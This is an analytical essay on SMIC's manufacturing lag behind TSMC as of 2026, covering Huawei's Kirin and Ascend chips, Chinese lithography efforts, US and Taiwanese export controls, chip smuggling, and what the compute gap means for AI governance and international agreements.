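Ahmad and Wagner published much more detailed measurements in June 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research company that had just opened a teardown laboratory to compete with TechInsights. They compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip that TSMC made on N6, a refinement of its 7nm process. Designers build logic circuits from rows of standard cells, so transistor density depends on the cells' height and the distance between neighbouring gates. The gates were 57nm apart in both chips, but SMIC's cells were 228nm high and TSMC's were 240nm, which gave SMIC a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC.

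These measurements also support Ahmad and Wagner's description of N+3 as third-generation 7nm rather than 5nm. SMIC's earlier 7nm process, N+2, had cells 252nm high and gates about 63nm apart, which by the same arithmetic gives about 93 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 is 22 percent denser, and TSMC's 5nm process, at about 138 million, is another 22 percent denser, so N+3 is about halfway between the two. Patel and colleagues had expected N+3 to exceed 130 million and Huawei to have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026. Lin claimed that SMIC could reach 5nm with its existing machines but gave no date, so the claim remains open.

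SMIC needed a more difficult process to achieve the extra density. Its finest wires repeat every 32.5nm and need quadruple patterning, while those on N6 are about 40nm apart and need only double patterning. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier and uses far more power than current rivals. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on one watt. Some of this difference is due to Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's manufacturing. Two other types of core couldn't sustain their rated top speeds, which suggests a problem with heat, power or stability.

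Projecting from the existing chip, Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's 5nm without EUV. SMIC would need shorter cells, closer gates and quadruple patterning on more layers. They find each change plausible by itself but expect the combination to be harder than the step to N+3.

### The lag from 2021 to 2026

The table applies the lag formula to 2021, 2023 and 2026.

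| Year | SMIC's best process | TSMC's equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14nm | 16nm, 2015 | 6 years |
| 2023 | N+2 | 7nm, 2018 | 5 years |
| 2026 | N+3, counted as 7nm | 7nm, 2018 | 8 years |
| 2026 | N+3, counted by density | 5nm, 2020, at the latest | at least 6 years |

The first row is the least certain. If SMIC was already making its Bitcoin chips in 2021, a year before TechInsights found one, the lag was only three years by this formula. Few people would have called SMIC a 7nm manufacturer on that basis, so the lag depends heavily on what counts as production. The dates for 2023 are firmer, and Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* calculates the same lag in the same way.

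The table has two rows for 2026 because the label and the density imply different lags. Density seems the better guide, since N+3 improves on N+2 in ways the label doesn't reflect. TSMC's 5nm process had passed N+3's density by 2020. By that measure, the lag grew by at least one year between 2023 and 2026. SMIC was advancing at about two-thirds of TSMC's earlier pace if the lag grew by exactly one year, and made no progress if it grew by three, as the 7nm label implies.

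TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* found a larger increase in the lag, from four years in 2023 to six by the time of the SemiAnalysis teardown, and mocked the idea that N+3 was a "significant advancement". TechInsights was criticising a competitor, but the two companies' measurements don't conflict much. Ahmad and Wagner also wrote that China was not closing the gap.

TSMC has meanwhile moved on to 2nm and plans to mass-produce 1.4nm chips in 2028, according to *Huawei unveils cutting-edge chip-development framework* (Ma, 2026). Its last few generations have taken longer than the two years its earlier ones took. This could make it easier for SMIC to keep its lag behind TSMC from growing in the 2030s, if it can make those generations at all.

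### Huawei's stacked chips

In May 2026 Huawei announced a plan to get around its lack of EUV. Under its proposed "tau scaling" principle, named after the Greek letter for time, engineers try to shorten the time signals take to travel instead of only shrinking transistors. Huawei aims for technology equivalent to the 1.4nm class by 2031, according to Van Gerven's *Huawei claims path to 1.4nm-class chips without leading-edge litho* (2026). The main method, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, which makes some of the longest wires much shorter. Fortune reported in *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) that SMIC's shares rose more than 18 percent after the announcement.

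Huawei promised 238 million transistors per square millimetre for its next phone chips, but industry insiders warned that the figure was not directly comparable with others, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei targets 1.4 nanometer chip performance by 2031 with new design architecture* (2026). Huawei counts the transistors on both stacked dies and divides by the area of one. By that method, two layers of N+3 would come to about 227 million, so Huawei could come close to its promised density without a finer process. Ahmad and Wagner applied the method to AMD's MI450X, a stacked chip made by TSMC, and got 460 million for 2026, compared with Huawei's target of 295 million for 2031.

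The first of these chips, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in autumn 2026, and the reviewing channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut one open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die, which does most of the computing, is made on N+3 and the lower one on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. The lower die is mostly cache memory and input/output circuits, according to Downing (2026) in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. Building a working stacked processor was a considerable achievement for Huawei, but SMIC was still as far behind in process technology as before.

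Stacking also uses more of SMIC's capacity, because every processor needs two good dies. Only the most expensive of the three main Mate 90 phones has the new chip, according to Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*. This might be because the chip is scarce or costly, but phone makers often reserve their best processor for the top model anyway. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged before the launch that the company still faced constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

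### Capacity, tool controls and Chinese lithography

How many advanced chips SMIC can make depends heavily on its lithography machines. In 2023 Patel and colleagues heard that its first 7nm factory would have 15 immersion DUV machines by mid-2024, and thought it could easily process 30,000 wafers a month. They assumed that each machine could do 165 exposures an hour and that each wafer needed 60. At those rates, 15 machines running nonstop would complete about 29,700 wafers in a 30-day month. Repairs would lower that total, but using older machines for some of the exposures would raise it. An output of 30,000 was therefore possible, but the number of machines was hearsay, and the calculation estimates capacity rather than actual production.

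The United States tightened its controls in October 2023 to close loopholes. On 2 December 2024 it announced another round and blacklisted about 100 more Chinese companies, including the toolmaker Naura, Taiwan News reported. In 2025 it restricted a wide range of chip-design software, but lifted the restrictions within two months as part of a trade deal over rare earths. Huawei, still on the Entity List, remained cut off and had to develop its own design software. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has made SMIC license N+2 and N+3 to another foundry, Hua Hong. Controls aimed at SMIC alone will have less effect if other factories can run the same processes.

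China is also trying to replace the foreign machines. In July 2026 a Shanghai company delivered the country's first five immersion DUV machines, and its 28nm programme moved on to tests in chip factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Luke James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. At that rate, replacing the machines Chinese factories have bought from abroad would take many years, even if the new ones work well.

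Chinese chips made with EUV are further off. Asia Times cited a December 2025 Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The prototype used parts from older ASML machines, according to StratNews Global's *China's Manhattan Project targets semiconductors*, so it doesn't show that China can make all the components itself.

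In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reported that it produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. Commercial chipmaking requires far more power, and experts doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that China was publicising its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that the export controls were pointless. He said China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

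## What the gap means for governing AI through computing power

SMIC's lag limits both the phone chips and the AI accelerators that China can make for itself. How much it limits Chinese AI is a separate question, which Chang did not address in his reported remarks.

### The argument in steps

Developers need many thousands of AI chips to train the most capable models and run them for users, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on ASML for its lithography machines. Governments with authority over these companies can therefore deny chips to a developer or attach conditions to a sale, such as reporting where the chips are. Computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms because officials can count chips, and a data centre full of them is hard to hide.

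Chang said that the United States and its allies control all the choke points. His remark supports the claim that few companies, in few countries, can supply the chips, though the link to AI governance is an inference.

Chang was talking about refusing supplies altogether, while some forms of compute governance need much finer control. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety research. Enforcing such a limit requires knowing how the chips are used after they are sold. A government could demand inspections as a condition of supply, but only from customers who still need its chips.

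### From years to computing power

If the performance of the best chips doubles every two years, a lag in years converts into a ratio:

leader's performance ÷ follower's performance = 2^(lag ÷ 2)

Chang's estimate of a five- to six-year lag then means chips about six to eight times weaker. By density, SMIC's lag in 2026 is at least six years, which makes its chips at least eight times weaker. The 7nm label implies a lag of eight years, which would make them sixteen times weaker. These ratios depend on an assumed doubling time, and designers can do better or worse than their factory's process would suggest.

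A country's total computing power also depends on how many accelerators it has. A factory's output of working dies is the number of wafers, times the dies per wafer, times the yield. The figures below are invented to show how these quantities combine.

| Per month | Leader | Follower | Follower with three times the wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers for accelerators | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 60 | 60 |
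| Yield | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Working dies | 720,000 | 180,000 | 540,000 |
| Performance per die | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total performance | 4,320,000 | 180,000 | 540,000 |
| Leader's advantage | | 24 times | 8 times |

In this example a sixfold gap between chips becomes a 24-fold gap in total computing power, because the follower also has fewer wafers and a lower yield. Tripling the wafers shrinks the gap to eightfold without any improvement in the chips. But accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. If the follower could buy or make only enough memory for 180,000 dies a month, the extra wafers would not increase its total computing power.

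In 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that 30,000 wafers a month at SMIC, with a 50 percent yield, could supply more than ten million dies a year of the size used in Nvidia's H100, its leading accelerator at the time. That yield looks generous. The H100's die is about 8.1 square centimetres, and at the defect rate they had heard from Chinese sources, the simple yield formula gives 32 percent. That would still mean more than six million dies, but they assumed that China could get the high-bandwidth memory, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

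Weaker chips also usually need more electricity to do the same work. This matters less in China than it would elsewhere, because China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

### Huawei's Ascend and Nvidia

In its September 2025 roadmap, Huawei scheduled its Ascend 950 accelerator for 2026 and gave its speed as one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations per second) on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia lists about 4.5 petaflops for its earlier Blackwell B200 and about 17.5 for Rubin, its new generation for 2026. By these specifications, Rubin is more than 17 times as fast as the Ascend 950.

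That comparison favors Nvidia, because Rubin is unusually fast at 8-bit work. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Rubin runs 4.4 times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, while older chips run about twice as fast. If the Ascend 950 follows the older pattern, the gap at 16 bits is about eightfold, which happens to match a six-year lag. These are all peak speeds, which neither chip reaches in real training.

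The difference in output is also large. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, a figure that included dies already in stock. A month later, Nvidia said it had orders for 20 million Blackwell and Rubin dies over 2025 and 2026, and had shipped six million of them. Actual deliveries may have differed, but these plans imply that Nvidia would ship roughly nine times as many dies as Huawei, and that most of Nvidia's would be much faster.

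Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, launched in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and reaches about 300 petaflops at 16 bits, compared with 180 for Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei's system uses almost four times as much power. A Chinese developer with enough accelerators and electricity can therefore build a powerful system, and is limited more by the number of chips than by the performance of each one.

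### Chips from outside China

Some of Huawei's accelerators contain dies made by TSMC, not by a Chinese manufacturer. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose chip matched Huawei's. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that government officials put the number of these TSMC dies at more than two million. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so that would be enough for about a million accelerators. Counting them as Chinese output overstates how well SMIC's factories are doing.

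Smuggling may have supplied even more computing power. SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each accelerator, with its share of servers and cooling, draws between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to 750,000 to a million accelerators. The estimate comes from a single company, and nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

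The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a company that reportedly agreed to buy $12 billion of Nvidia's AI chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that some of them may have gone to China. A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* put Nvidia's sales to China through this connection at more than $7 billion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether US officials mishandled their investigation.

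Chinese companies also bought many Nvidia chips legally. To comply with the October 2022 rule, Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. Patel and colleagues thought the slower connections made little difference to most training, and expected China to have more than a million Nvidia chips of the A100's class or better by the end of 2024. For comparison, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s.

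### The rules in late 2026

In October 2023 the United States stopped using the speed of connections between chips as a criterion for its export controls and restricted the A800 and H800. Nvidia replaced them with the much slower H20. Washington began requiring licences for that chip in April 2025, then agreed in August to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for chips of about that level case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them.

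The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with chips outside China. Until then, a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a foreign data centre. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, said the rule would stop companies from getting around the controls in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions:

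- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. Linked data centres count as one.
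- Existing providers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for qualifying US-owned customers, because of the risk of diversion.
- Foundries have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted one, which should make another Sophgo harder.

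The same rule formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had never enforced. The cancelled parts included controls on the trained weights of AI models, so US policy now relies even more on hardware controls.

The new threshold is low compared with frontier training. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold of 12 million equals about 760 of them. At 40 percent of their peak, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold for a frontier model. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for research or a modest service without triggering the rule. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run finished models overseas. If so, the rule will make the supply of chips inside China more important.

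Enforcement also depends on Taiwan, where companies assemble many of Nvidia's chips into servers. As of June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). When Taiwan detained alleged chip smugglers that May, in the first known case, it had to charge them with falsifying documents. Officials suspected that the detainees had already sent at least one batch of servers through Japan to Hong Kong. Taiwan's existing blacklist covers only named companies such as Huawei and SMIC, but the government was considering controls on sales to every customer in China, which would let prosecutors treat the smuggling itself as a crime.

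Taiwan had not decided how closely to follow the US rules. Its leaders are uneasy about restricting an industry the island's economy depends on, and in 2025 they dropped curbs on chip exports to South Africa after two days.

### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

China's best models are months behind the American ones, while its chip factories are years behind TSMC. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, put the gap between models at 3 to 12 months and closing fast, according to the Chinese translation of its report in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). In October 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best US model, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026). The same month, the state-run China Daily claimed in *China narrowing AI gap with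 US* (2026) that the performance gap was about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

General scores can hide large differences in particular skills. In July the US and British governments' AI testing institutes examined Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gives their results, includes a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap may also be widening again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that it could reach nine months. Ahmed listed export controls among the causes, along with a crackdown on distillation, in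 which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Distillation and imported chips explain part of the difference between the two gaps. Better algorithms explain more of it, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

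By a rough calculation, a developer would need about 8,000 Rubin chips to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, or 64,000 chips an eighth as fast. Even if each of the slower chips used two dies, that would take less than a tenth of the Ascend dies that Huawei planned for 2026. A six-year lag therefore makes a training run of this size more expensive for a Chinese company but does not prevent it. But the company may lack the algorithms, which Anthropic has not published.

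Computing power still matters, though. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Only part of that spending goes to final training runs. Companies also use computing power to run experiments, including those that lead to better algorithms, and to serve models to customers. A country short of chips could train a strong model and still be unable to run it for many users or in thousands of copies at once, and its researchers could test fewer ideas.

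The finding is more awkward for rules based on the size of a training run. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models, and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Lowering the threshold helps for a while, but if algorithms keep improving, regulators will have to keep lowering it, and more developers will be able to reach it each time.

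### Buying time or speeding up self-sufficiency

Supporters of the controls say they provide time. A leading developer that wants to pause for safety work can do so for about as long as its lead lasts, so a nine-month lead allows a much longer pause than a three-month one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that well-enforced controls could give the United States and its allies a lead, perhaps a lasting one. The extra time improves safety only if developers use it for safety work, and controls on China do not reduce competition between American companies.

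The other benefit supporters see is leverage. China might accept limits on AI in exchange for chips, and inspectors could verify an agreement more easily if every advanced chip came from a few known factories. Anthropic's figures weaken this argument somewhat. backslashN called them "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power, because a group with few chips and good algorithms might escape notice. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could cut this to 10²⁶, which is still a large project. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so an agreed pause could not last as long. That inference seems right to me, whatever the exact figures.

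Critics answer that the controls push China to replace the suppliers that give the allies their influence. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors. Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips to China, as Amodei had in holding back Chinese rivals, but Huawei's history supports Huang's point. Losing access to TSMC made Huawei the customer that SMIC needed to develop its 7nm process. China had sought and funded self-sufficiency long before that, so the controls cannot be the only cause, but they gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy Chinese chips.

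Selling Nvidia's chips to China would reduce its incentive to develop its own, but it would also give Chinese developers more computing power immediately. Beijing may also resist the sales, since it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 in 2025. The choice depends partly on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. If they arrive within a few years, while SMIC still can't make enough good chips, denying China computing power now matters more than keeping it dependent. If they take fifteen years, China may have its own EUV machines by then, and the allies will have used up their influence early.

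The critics' other worry, that the controls make cooperation harder, is related to Chang's warning that decoupling would slow everybody down. An agreement to limit AI would eventually have to cover accelerators from Chinese factories, which the allies could inspect only with China's consent. The US government has said it wants as large a lead as possible, so Chinese officials have reason to suspect that inspections would also be used to extend that lead.
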